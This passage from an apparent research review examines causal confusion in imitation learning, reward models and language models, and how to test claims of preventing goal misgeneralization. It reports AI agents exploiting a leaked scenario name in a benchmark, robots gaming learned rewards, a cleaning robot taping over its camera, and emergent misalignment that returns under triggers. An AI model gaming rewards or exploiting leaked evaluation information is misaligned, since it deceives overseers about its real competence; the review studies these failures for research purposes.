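Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If the learner can reproduce the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, and it will reach situations that the expert never visited, only further help from the expert guarantees a good result. In the intermediate regime, the learner can't reproduce the expert exactly, but the expert visited every situation at least occasionally. For this regime, they propose running the learner in a simulator to see where it goes and reweighting the recordings to match. If the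 learner spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, each recording of that situation counts ten times. This achieves the Tε rate without new queries to the expert, provided that the estimated weights are accurate.

In their experiments, plain cloning nearly matched the expert on standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, for instance, it scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554. The original clones of de Haan and colleagues also approached the expert, so this result doesn't contradict their work. Spencer and colleagues challenge that work more directly by reporting that they repeated the earlier experiments with stronger optimization and other networks and got "reasonable results", but the main text gives no scores for these reruns.

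They agree that unlimited data would not help if the expert had acted on something the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses that case. In its smallest example, a prize is hidden in one of two boxes, and an expert who knows which one always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the real chance is 1/2.

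A longer example has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best to a third of their previous value. But if the learner treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the pull multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two factors double the odds, so the learner becomes more confident in an arm after losing on it. In two of three sample runs of this kind, the learner settled on a wrong arm.

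The learner can correct this by treating its own past actions as interventions, do(a), which are evidence about hidden facts only through their effects. In the braking example, the learner would ignore the dashboard light and combine camera reports over time. After a long clear stretch, one report of a pedestrian raises the probability that someone is there to 29%, and a second in a row raises it to 88%, so the car brakes one frame late.

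That example also shows when each diagnosis applies. If the camera were perfect, following it would match the expert in every frame and the light would add no information, so enough data would solve the problem. If the camera is wrong 5% of the time, the most accurate predictor never brakes, and more recordings of the same kind only reinforce that rule.

Ortega and colleagues train a learner to make this correction by letting it act while an expert who knows the hidden facts names the right action at each step. They considered it an open problem to learn the correction only from recordings of an expert, because the recordings don't show what the same expert would have done after the learner's mistake. Progress on that problem requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

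### Two attempts from 2026

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes that designers know the causal diagram, the map of which variables influence which. It also assumes that hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and that the structure is the same at every step. An algorithm uses the diagram to work out which inputs are safe, and a standard imitation method then learns from those.

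In the main example, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass affects nothing else in the environment, so the algorithm excludes it. A second set of mazes has a humanoid robot, ground tremors and a vibration sensor. The table gives success rates after the wind or tremors changed. SQIL and IQ-Learn are imitation methods that also practise in the environment.

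| Maze | Expert | Cloning: all inputs → safe inputs | SQIL: all → safe | IQ-Learn: all → safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% → 77.9% | 0% → 90.7% | 0% → 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% → 39.8% | 0% → 45.0% | 0% → 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% → 10.4% | 0.1% → 24.7% | 2.4% → 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% → 8.0% | 0% → 8.0% | 0% → 3.0% |

In the ant mazes, removing one input raised performance from total failure to near-expert level. The differences for cloning in the largest humanoid maze are within the margin of error. Even with safe inputs, cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze but only 31% in the medium humanoid maze, because small errors accumulated over longer routes.

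Before the wind changed, the methods that practise in the environment earned about the same with the compass as without it, even though they were already choosing their own actions. The compass did harm because the environment changed, whereas the dashboard light does harm through feedback. This is good evidence for the feature claim under a harsh shift, but little evidence for the method claim, because Tagor and colleagues supplied the diagram that identifies the compass as useless.

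Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, handle the same kind of external change without needing to observe the hidden variable. In their example, a doctor acts on a patient's vital signs and on an earlier condition that the learner sees only through a noisy measurement. Their method, CausIL, aims for the action the doctor would most often choose if the vital signs were set to given values and the hidden condition varied as it does in the whole population. They prove that recordings are enough to determine this action if the doctor follows the same rule everywhere, every combination of vital signs and hidden condition can occur, and the earlier vital signs and the noisy measurement carry enough separate information about the condition.

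In simulations, CausIL made fewer errors than cloning when the measurements or the population changed. Another test used real intensive-care records, but with simulated treatment decisions, because the records don't include the doctors' actions.

This robustness can reduce how often the learner matches the expert. Suppose a doctor treats patients with low blood pressure aggressively only if their lactate, a marker of poor circulation, is high. Suppose also that 30% of all patients have high lactate, but 80% of those with low blood pressure do. A clone given only blood pressure treats all the low-pressure patients aggressively and matches the doctor's decision for 80% of them. CausIL's target uses the 30% figure, so it withholds aggressive treatment and matches the doctor for only 20%. In a hospital where only 20% of low-pressure patients have high lactate, the clone matches the doctor for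 20% of them and CausIL's target for 80%. Bo and Ghassami say that using the measurements typically helps when nothing shifts.

### Incompetence or the wrong goal?

Most of these failures are capability misgeneralization. A robot that falls over or a car that never sets off isn't skilfully pursuing any goal. The copycat wouldn't overcome any obstacle to "keep doing the same thing", even if one described that as its goal. Part of Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does fit, because the masked network already contains a working policy that a few trials can select, but the learner isn't competently pursuing some other goal.

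An example with a robot arm comes closer to goal misgeneralization. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider demonstrations in which a person always picks up a coffee cup next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. If someone moved the bowl and the robot reached smoothly for the empty space next to it, that would be goal misgeneralization. Dai and colleagues found that robots trained with existing methods could focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee when it was gone. That failure alone doesn't show whether the robot had learned a wrong goal or was just confused. To prevent it, they have the teacher put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe them in words. They report more successes in new situations, and less total teaching time, than with methods that have to infer the relevant objects.

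### What a few dozen trials can settle

De Haan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the method claim. Their learner found the true causes in tens of episodes, in environments where knowing the causes helped a great deal. But it had a short list of candidate features, most of them already separate, and a reliable score. It also had the advantage that the proxy failed as soon as the learner acted, so every episode tested whether it should rely on the previous action.

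The coin game doesn't allow such a test, because nothing the agent does in the training levels separates the coin from the right-hand end. The regression would give no basis for choosing a policy that takes only the coin as input over one that takes only the wall, no matter how many episodes it used.

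## Large pretrained models and extreme shift

Training a language model is largely imitation learning. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a huge, fixed collection of text. People then use it to answer questions, write code or operate computers. Like the cloned drivers, it learns from records of other people's choices and then has to act on its own. But its training texts are far more varied than any driving log, and many of them discuss causes explicitly. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether these differences are enough to prevent causal confusion.

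### The 2022 argument against relying on scale

The Alignment Forum post that introduced the shorts and ice cream example argued against the expectation that larger models would become generally competent through ordinary training on ever larger static datasets.

More data may not correct a model's predictions when a cause is hidden. If we pool equal numbers of records from a sunny town and a cloudy town, without recording the weather or the town, 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream. The true rates are 86.2% in the sunny town and 57.5% in the cloudy one. A million more records from each town would leave the estimate at 77%. Adding records from the place where we plan to use the model doesn't fix this either, unless the model has information that distinguishes those records from the rest.

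The post also argued that when people train a model to predict and then let it make decisions, its decisions create situations that the training data didn't contain. It predicted capability misgeneralization, or goal misgeneralization if causal confusion affected the model's representation of its goal. It treated causal confusion as a safety problem because the confusion seemed more likely to stop a large model from reasoning with human concepts than to stop it from becoming highly competent.

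The first part of the argument has a gap because a language model reads a long passage before each prediction, not just one record. Suppose the passage lists what ten people in the same town wore on ten earlier days. People wear shorts 68% of the time in the sunny town and 32% of the time in the cloudy one. If seven of the ten wore shorts, the best estimate for the next person in shorts is 85.5%, and if only three did, it is 60.2%. The errors are about 1 and 3 percentage points, down from about 9 and 20 without the passage. Using the surrounding text as a domain label in this way also lowers the average training error, so ordinary training favours it.

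The second part of the argument still holds. Suppose a shop in the cloudy town follows the model's advice and gives everyone free shorts. All ten people in the passage now wear shorts, so the model infers that the passage describes the sunny town and predicts that about 86% will buy ice cream, when the true rate is 38%. Context can replace a missing label only while nobody interferes with the clues, and the model's own actions may do so.

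### How the objections have aged

Several readers of the post thought it underestimated how much models can learn from text. One pointed out that pretraining data contain both specific causal facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science by reading. Another reader replied that babies constantly run experiments, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and that language models can't. The first reader expected a great deal of pretraining and a little interactive training to make up for the lack of experiments.

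That expectation has been a good forecast of models' competence. Developers now commonly supplement pretraining with feedback on a model's own outputs, and language models have helped to find new algorithms and mathematical proofs. The post's defenders doubted more narrowly whether models would learn causal reasoning *robustly*, and recent tests give that doubt some support.

Another objection treats learning as compression. It holds that a model explaining more and more data with limited capacity should discard shallow patterns in favour of the true causal structure, which explains all the data. This argument has some force when the data contain exceptions to the shallow pattern, but it doesn't apply to the coin game, where "go right" explained every reward as well as "get the coin" did and was probably simpler. Even exceptions may not be enough, since one commenter noted that ordinary training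 can rely on spurious correlations when the training data include counterexamples.

The post described fine-tuning, a smaller round of training after pretraining, as the most important open question. A reader cited evidence that a pretrained network often already represents the reliable features, so that retraining its last layer is enough to make it use them. If this is generally true, the method claim is much easier to satisfy for large models than for small networks trained from scratch. But the retraining data still have to include cases where the proxy fails, and somebody has to know the right answer in those cases.

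The most important objection here is that causal confusion is a problem of capability, not of alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers intend). One commenter argued that every system misjudges some new situations, and that such errors are a minor part of the danger from a superintelligent system. The reply conceded that a generally intelligent system would almost by definition not be causally confused, but the post claimed that static training might never produce such a system.

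This objection is sound for beliefs about the world but not for goals. A model that is wrong about tides or computer networks is less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to correct it. But the cleaning robot that taped over the lens had accurate beliefs about the room, and making it more capable would not have given it the goal of cleaning the floor.

### Learning to experiment by watching

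In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that passive data can include the results of interventions, as when someone reads a report of an experiment. Much of the pessimism rests on treating passive data as purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system that had only watched experiments could then run useful ones of its own.

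Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others. It is then told which variable to maximize and chooses the best intervention. The learner is a network with a long memory, trained by behavioural cloning.

The training data came from 1,277 possible graph structures, none of which had D influencing E, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated through a common cause. At test time, the learner chose its own actions in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. A learner that had memorized which variables mattered during training would ignore D, while one that had learned the expert's method would set D to 4, detect the jump in E, and use that result when asked to maximize E.

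The learner came close to the best achievable reward in the new graphs. Lampinen and colleagues also compared its choices with simple rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or picking the variable most correlated with the target. Its actions matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, it also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen the expert test.

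Their other experiments are closer to goal misgeneralization. An agent has to pick the odd one out among objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In one set of training data, the rewarded object was unique in all three properties, so the rewards didn't show which property mattered. This is the same ambiguity as in the coin game, but with three candidate goals. During training, some agents also had to predict a sentence of explanation, for example that the object was uniquely square. In the test, a different object was unique in each property. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

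So language can determine which goal an agent learns even when its rewards leave the goal ambiguous. The information came from whoever wrote the explanations, and the agents would have followed the wrong explanation just as readily.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a text version of the game without fine-tuning it. In the prompt's four worked episodes, only two of the game's three dimensions were ever correct. Chinchilla could generalize the strategy to the third dimension only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It also needed a strong prompt, which the researchers selected by testing candidates on the two familiar dimensions.

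These results refute the claim that passive training can teach only correlations, but they don't show that pretraining usually teaches a system to experiment. The graphs were small, the expert was nearly perfect, and there were very few possible experiments. The learner also had to be able to intervene at test time, because observation alone was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues expect actively trained systems to develop more robust strategies.

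### What newer models do with an experiment

Early tests of language models were mostly questions about short descriptions. *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs* (Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler, 2022) found that models did worse when the form of a question conflicted with its content, which suggests they relied partly on presentation.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test. A model designs drones by dividing protection among seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers evaluate on 1,000 more. In one family of scenarios, the model sees the damage only on drones that return. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the survivors tend to have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore looks sensible, but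 it lowers the drone's chance of returning.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and its drones survived 68.0% of the time. The best possible designs survive 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the family of scenarios.

| Strategy | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Submit the starting design unchanged | 49.0% |
| Choose protection values at random | 52.0% |
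| Experiment at random, then let a language model analyse the results | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5, standard reasoning | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% |

The best model therefore covered somewhat more than half of the distance from the starting design to the optimum. This shows skill, but only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the mechanism. The AI judges that awarded this credit agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The designs are harder to dispute, and in about one in ten sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one.

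Removing the selection bias raised survival from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents that ran their own experiments, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that received all the data at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that early biased observations lead an agent to run experiments that produce more biased data. This is a small-scale version of the feedback problem described in the 2022 post, although the two conditions differed in other ways and the gain was only 1.5 points larger for the agents that ran their own experiments.

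The newest models in the study were from the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 generation, and developers have released stronger ones since. The scores correlated only weakly with other benchmarks, so we can't predict from general progress how much better the newer models would score.

The software that ran the game accidentally gave agents a shortcut by leaking the name of the hidden scenario. Agents from 13 models repeated this name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials, and stronger models generally did so more often. On the affected trials, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers removed the name. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% with the name and 66% without it. The higher rate is above the calculated optimum for either family of scenarios, so knowing the scenario may not fully explain the difference.

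One agent read a scenario's name, noticed the words "trap" and "shift", and concluded that conditions would change before the final test. It had correctly identified useful information that the designers hadn't meant it to use, so its shortcut didn't come from confusion about causes. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate how often current models rely on proxies absorbed in training, which are a different kind of shortcut that a model needn't recognize as one.

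### Robust on average

The best-known early evidence that varied pretraining improves robustness came from image recognition. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions using about 400 million pairs from the internet. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers on sketches and other unusual pictures of familiar objects, and the variety of its training pictures seems to have been the main reason. If a network sees cows in fields, kitchens, cartoons and museums, grass is no longer a reliable way to recognize a cow.

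Varied training data break a proxy only if they happen to vary that proxy. The 2022 post gave the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that used CLIP. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it made the sign red in eight of ten pictures. A commenter blamed CLIP's training, which mostly contrasted a picture with captions for completely different pictures. Distinguishing a stop sign from a shark doesn't require knowing whether the sign or the flowers are green. The commenter expected that adding pairs that resemble each other more closely would easily fix this. That is plausible, but developers would first have to identify which contrast is missing.

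A good average can hide such a gap. Suppose a model that follows a proxy is 99% accurate in 999 domains and 10% accurate in the one domain where the proxy breaks. Its average is 98.9%. A model that follows the cause and is 98% accurate everywhere has a lower average, so ordinary training and an ordinary benchmark would both select the proxy model. The causal model has the higher average only if the proxy breaks in more than about one domain in 89.

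Testing on more domains helps slowly. If one domain in a thousand breaks the proxy, a benchmark of 100 randomly chosen domains has a 90% chance of including no such domain. This is another reason to be cautious about accuracy on the line, which can hold across every tested domain and still fail in an important one that wasn't tested.

### Learning a goal from people's ratings

Pretraining doesn't give a model a goal in the way that a reward does. Developers often supply one by asking people which of two outputs they prefer, training a reward model to predict the answers, and then training the main model to score highly. If r(A) is the reward model's score for output A, the usual assumption is

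P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The target here is a rating, and what causes a rating varies from person to person. Suppose a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one, and raters who check the facts prefer the correct answer 88% of the time. Raters who don't check prefer it only 27% of the time, because length impresses them. If 80% of the raters check, the correct answer wins 76% of comparisons, but if only 20% check, the same answer wins just 39%.

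This is the ice-cream problem again, with the raters' diligence in place of the sun, because a variable that the reward model usually can't see causes a concept shift. Both problems that the causal predictors had in Nastl and Hardt's tables, missing causes and unstable effects, are present here. Length is also a cause of the careless raters' ratings, so a method that correctly identified the causes of ratings would keep it. To exclude length, designers have to decide that these ratings are mistaken.

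In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem with simulated robots. They generated preferences from a known "true" reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximize the reward model's score.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
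|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse robot a higher score than the better one. The robots had learned to do what the reward model scored highly, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the results. One robot arm folded itself up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target.

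The feeding robot shows why selecting the right features isn't enough. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. The best reward is −|d|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where d is positive and −d fits equally well. The reward model learned −d, which keeps rising as the spoon goes past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The distance between spoon and mouth is a cause of the true reward, but the reward model used it in the wrong way, and removing the non-causal features did not help with this task.

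In the reaching task, success improved greatly and almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed features such as joint speeds. This supports the claim about features in a setting where optimization pushes the system far from its training data. The feeding task adds the condition that the learner must also get the relation between cause and target right where it has no data.

Noise in the preferences made the problem worse, and validation accuracy was little help in detecting it. Some reward models that were 99.5% accurate on validation data produced worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate and had learned from less data. Missing causes also did damage. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward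 succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted view, so the hidden information was important for learning the goal but hardly needed for carrying it out.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The 2022 post on the workshop version, Tien et al. (2022), *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, includes a fair warning against extrapolating from small networks trained on few preferences and without pretraining. The robot setting was easier in one respect, though, because every preference came from a single fixed reward function, so there was no disagreement between raters.

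These failures are borderline cases of goal misgeneralization. Tien and colleagues distinguish them from it because their robots trained on a faulty reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) draws a closer connection. It describes reward confusion as causal confusion during reward learning and notes that causal confusion can lead an agent to optimize an incorrect goal. In both kinds of failure, a learner has fitted its data with the wrong rule. When the reward is learned, the reward model can misgeneralize before the agent has learned anything, and the agent can then faithfully pursue the resulting goal.

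### Causal reward models

Several groups have tried to make reward models rely on the causes of an answer's quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. A large language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

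Crome uses a second set of examples to train the reward model to ignore spurious attributes. It takes a pair of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. This method has an advantage over deleting known proxies because nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance.

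The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM is a rival method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| Model that the reward model starts from | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

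The gains over ordinary reward models are substantial. Those over RRM vary, and on the hardest chat questions Crome sometimes did worse than RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on inputs altered without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But the alterations reduced its accuracy by 19.8%, nearly as much as the 21.5% reduction for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on the altered inputs also appeared on the unaltered ones, so this is stronger evidence that Crome is a better reward model than that it withstands shifts.

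In another test, the reward models chose the best of several answers, a mild form of the optimization that made Tien's robots fail. When there were 32 answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases, lost in 22%, and tied in the rest. Its lead grew with the number of answers, which is encouraging. However, GPT-4 judged the picks, and it may share some preferences with the language model that wrote Crome's training examples.

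Crome takes its causal attributes from that language model instead of discovering them. It still beat RRM by 2.6 points with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, so it doesn't need the strongest one available. But it does need the model's criteria for quality to match the intended ones. Srivastava and colleagues also explicitly assume that the relation between the causal attributes and the reward would stay the same with different raters. In the example of the careful and careless raters, this is true only if "reward" means the rating a careful rater would give. The assumption is then a decision about whose judgment counts, which rating data can't confirm.

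*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that separates a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical problems, CausalRM gave preferred answers almost the same average score regardless of their length. Training on data with planted sycophantic phrasing instead of clean data lowered its accuracy by an average of 1.7 points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 points on new kinds, but CausalRM remained the most accurate method on both.

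This is good evidence that causal reward modelling can reduce a reward model's reliance on proxies such as length and flattery. Researchers already knew about both proxies when they designed the tests. The tests also changed the wording of answers but kept the same raters and the same general kind of task.

### Shifts that nobody has tested

An extreme shift puts a system in a kind of situation that none of its training domains contained, and separates features that always occurred together in training. Moving a model from short, supervised tasks to weeks of autonomous work would be an extreme shift, while moving an income predictor from one American region to another is not.

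A situation that rarely arises in any one decision can be almost certain to arise during a long project. If different actions would be best under the proxy and the goal in one decision out of 10,000, and decisions are independent, a task of 20 decisions has a 0.2% chance of including such a case, while a project of 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. In a long project, however, the decisions won't be independent, because the system's earlier actions shape its later situations.

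Other examples involve a change in the system's power or in the people around it. A model might start doing work that no rater can check, gain access to the program that scores it, or work alongside thousands of copies of itself. Existing experiments include a similar but smaller change for each of these.

| Shift | Closest experiment | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| From short supervised tasks to long autonomous work | Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent, trained on 25 steps and tested on 200 | Pretrained models on tasks lasting days or weeks |
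| From work that raters can check to work they can't | Nait El Barj and Sautory's use of GPT-4 to judge paths through mazes that it mostly could not solve | Work where checking is also beyond the judge |
| Access to the scoring process | The leaked scenario names that Chen and colleagues discovered | Whether causal training would make a model leave such information alone |
| A change in a hidden cause | The robot mazes of Tagor and colleagues, with changed wind or tremors | Hidden causes that nobody has put on a diagram |
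| From acting alone to acting among many copies | None of the experiments on causal training | All of it |

None of these experiments compares causal training with ordinary training in a large pretrained model under an extreme shift. For long autonomous work, work that can't be checked, and large groups of copies of a model, the two haven't been compared even at small scale.

The robot maze experiments come closest to this setting, but GAIL never succeeded in the humanoid mazes, even with a correct causal diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for the text a language model learns from or for the judgments of the people who rate its outputs.

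## How to test a method that claims to prevent goal misgeneralization

Anyone who claims that a method prevents goal misgeneralization has to show that agents trained with it follow the intended goal when a proxy stops matching that goal, and that agents trained on the same data without it don't. For example, a hypothetical hospital robot is supposed to deliver each tray to whichever of five wards is on the tray's label. In every training run, the correct ward has a green light over its door.

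### Breaking the proxy in three ways

The intended goal is to go to the ward named on the label, and the suspected proxy is to go to the ward with the light. To confirm that the two coincide in training, the tester runs a scripted robot that ignores labels and heads for the light. If this robot earns the full reward, the training reward doesn't favor following the label over following the light. If it earns less, the training data already penalize the proxy, and a robot might learn to follow the label through ordinary training, without the method being tested.

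The tester then removes the light, moves it to a random door, and finally places it only over wrong doors.

| Robot's rule | Lights off | Light over a random door | Light always over a wrong door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the ward on the label | Right ward | Right ward | Right ward |
| Go to the light | Lost | Lit ward, right 1 time in 5 | Lit ward, never right |
| Go to the light if there is one, otherwise read the label | Right ward | Lit ward, right 1 time in 5 | Lit ward, never right |
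| Read the label, but never enter a lit ward | Right ward | Right 4 times in 5 | Right ward |

Each test catches a problem that another misses. With the lights off, the third robot seems to work perfectly and the second only seems lost. The fourth robot, which might result from too much training with misplaced lights, fails only when a randomly placed light is over the correct door.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a test of the last kind for image classifiers, using generated pictures of four dog breeds. In one version, the background is desert for 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other, and dirt for the same proportions of labradors. In the test pictures, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the labradors are in the desert.

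The tester should also check that ordinarily trained robots fail the test. If they pass, there is no failure for the method to prevent. Salaudeen and colleagues found roughly this problem in most popular benchmarks.

### Scoring each episode

The tester gives each episode one of three scores. Delivering the tray to the ward on the label counts as pursuing the intended goal. Delivering it smoothly to the wrong ward, with the light over its door, counts as competently pursuing the proxy. Getting stuck, dropping the tray or ending up in any other ward counts as incompetence. When the light is over the right door, a delivery there doesn't distinguish the goal from the proxy, so the tester leaves it out of both rates.

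An agent will sometimes appear to pursue a proxy by accident. A robot that chose doors at random would end up at a misplaced light in one run out of five. The tester needs to compare the robot's results with that rate, just as Langosco and colleagues needed to know how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

The tester should fix the scoring rules before seeing any results. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues don't set a formal reference value either, though they show a random policy's score in two of their examples. Without fixed rules, someone who likes the method could count every clumsy trip to the light as incompetence.

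A single average score can't replace classifying failures as incompetence or pursuit of the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports, in a case study of goal misgeneralization, that the agent "gets stuck" when the goal or the lava moves. The agent could be unable to navigate the new layout, or it could be heading for the goal's old position.

Scores for the final result can also miss a shortcut completely. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer factual questions and maths problems, with web search and a Python interpreter available. In one experiment, every factual question in training carried a tag that looked like a web-index number. When the same tag appeared on school maths problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4%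 without it), so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem. An unnecessary search is more a bad habit than a goal, but the same thing could happen with a more important proxy.

### Ordinary training on the same data

Causal methods often use extra data, because they need several domains or examples in which the proxy varies. The most important control is therefore ordinary training on the same data. Without it, the tester may credit the method with a benefit that came from the data.

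Suppose a team adds training runs with the light over a random door, so that these make up 5% of the total, and then trains its robot with a causal method. The figures below are invented. Each row describes 1,000 test runs with the light always over a wrong door.

| Training method | Training data | Right ward | Lit ward | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 8% | 86% | 6% |
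| Causal | Original | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| Ordinary | With varied lights | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Causal | With varied lights | 92% | 3% | 5% |

Proxy pursuit fell from 86% in the first row to 3% in the last, and the team could truthfully report that drop. But ordinary training on the same data reduced it to 4%, so the varied lights account for 82 of the 83 percentage points. The remaining point means little, since two equally good robots could easily differ by that much over 1,000 runs.

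The causal method might still have an advantage if the light were misplaced in, say, only 0.1% of training runs, so the team should repeat the comparison with several percentages of misplaced lights.

In a similar case, Yang and colleagues added a reward term that penalized every tool call an AI judge considered unnecessary. Without it, an instruction to put the answer between special markers raised the search rate on hard maths problems by 21.7 points. The penalty reduced this increase to zero, but so did keeping the ordinary reward and using maths problems instead of factual questions for 30% of the training examples that contained the instruction. The penalty's one advantage is that designers can use it without knowing which cue to vary.

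### Equal competence, fair selection and unexpected proxies

A method can look safe because it produces less capable agents. Suppose the ordinary robot delivers 95% of its trays in normal runs and the causal robot delivers only 60%. If the causal robot gets lost more often, its rate of proxy pursuit would be about 54%, compared with 86% for the ordinary robot, even if the method had no effect on its goal. The tester should compare robots that do equally well when the label and the light agree.

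In Yang and colleagues' experiments, search-related cues on factual questions produced large shortcuts, but code-related cues on maths problems had no clear effect. During training, accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on new maths problems stayed at 45–50%. A tester who looked only at the maths cues might have concluded that this kind of training resists shortcuts, when the model had barely learned from the maths problems.

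The same doubt applies to their penalty for unnecessary tool calls. They report its results only on maths problems, where the model doesn't need to search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would get the same perfect score, so the test should also include questions that require a search.

Choosing a method's settings by its test results can make a useless method look good. Suppose one training run in ten produces a robot that reads labels, whatever the method. A team that tries 20 settings and keeps the robot that does best with misplaced lights has an 88% chance of finding at least one such robot. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz guarded against this by giving every method the same number of trials, 20, and asking researchers to disclose any use of the test domain to choose settings. They also repeated their study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, in case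 one method had won only through a lucky search.

For the hospital robot, the team could choose settings using one proxy and keep another for the final test. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they chose models using a separate group of hospitals.

The choice of test can also favour one method over another. Lynch and colleagues tuned all their methods with the same procedure. With the smaller of two pretrained networks, ordinary training averaged 63.1% and the best specialized method averaged 71.9%. But they set the difficulty levels according to how well an ordinarily trained classifier did, which may exaggerate ordinary training's disadvantage on the hard levels. Even so, invariant risk minimization averaged 60.6%, which is lower than ordinary training.

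Passing every test with lights doesn't show that the robot reads labels. Perhaps the correct ward's door was also always open in training, and nobody noticed. The tests moved the light but left the doors alone, so a robot that had switched from following lights to following open doors would have delivered every tray correctly. A separate team should look for such features in the training data, build tests for them and keep those tests secret until training is over. Otherwise the developers may only stop the robot from relying on the proxies they listed, and conclude that they have prevented all goal misgeneralization.

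*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem with three treatments for emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. One treatment was to mix harmless examples into the training data. All three could appear to work on standard evaluations, but the misbehaviour came back when certain triggers were present. Some triggers were hard to predict or list in advance, so a separate team might miss them too.

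### What a clean result supports

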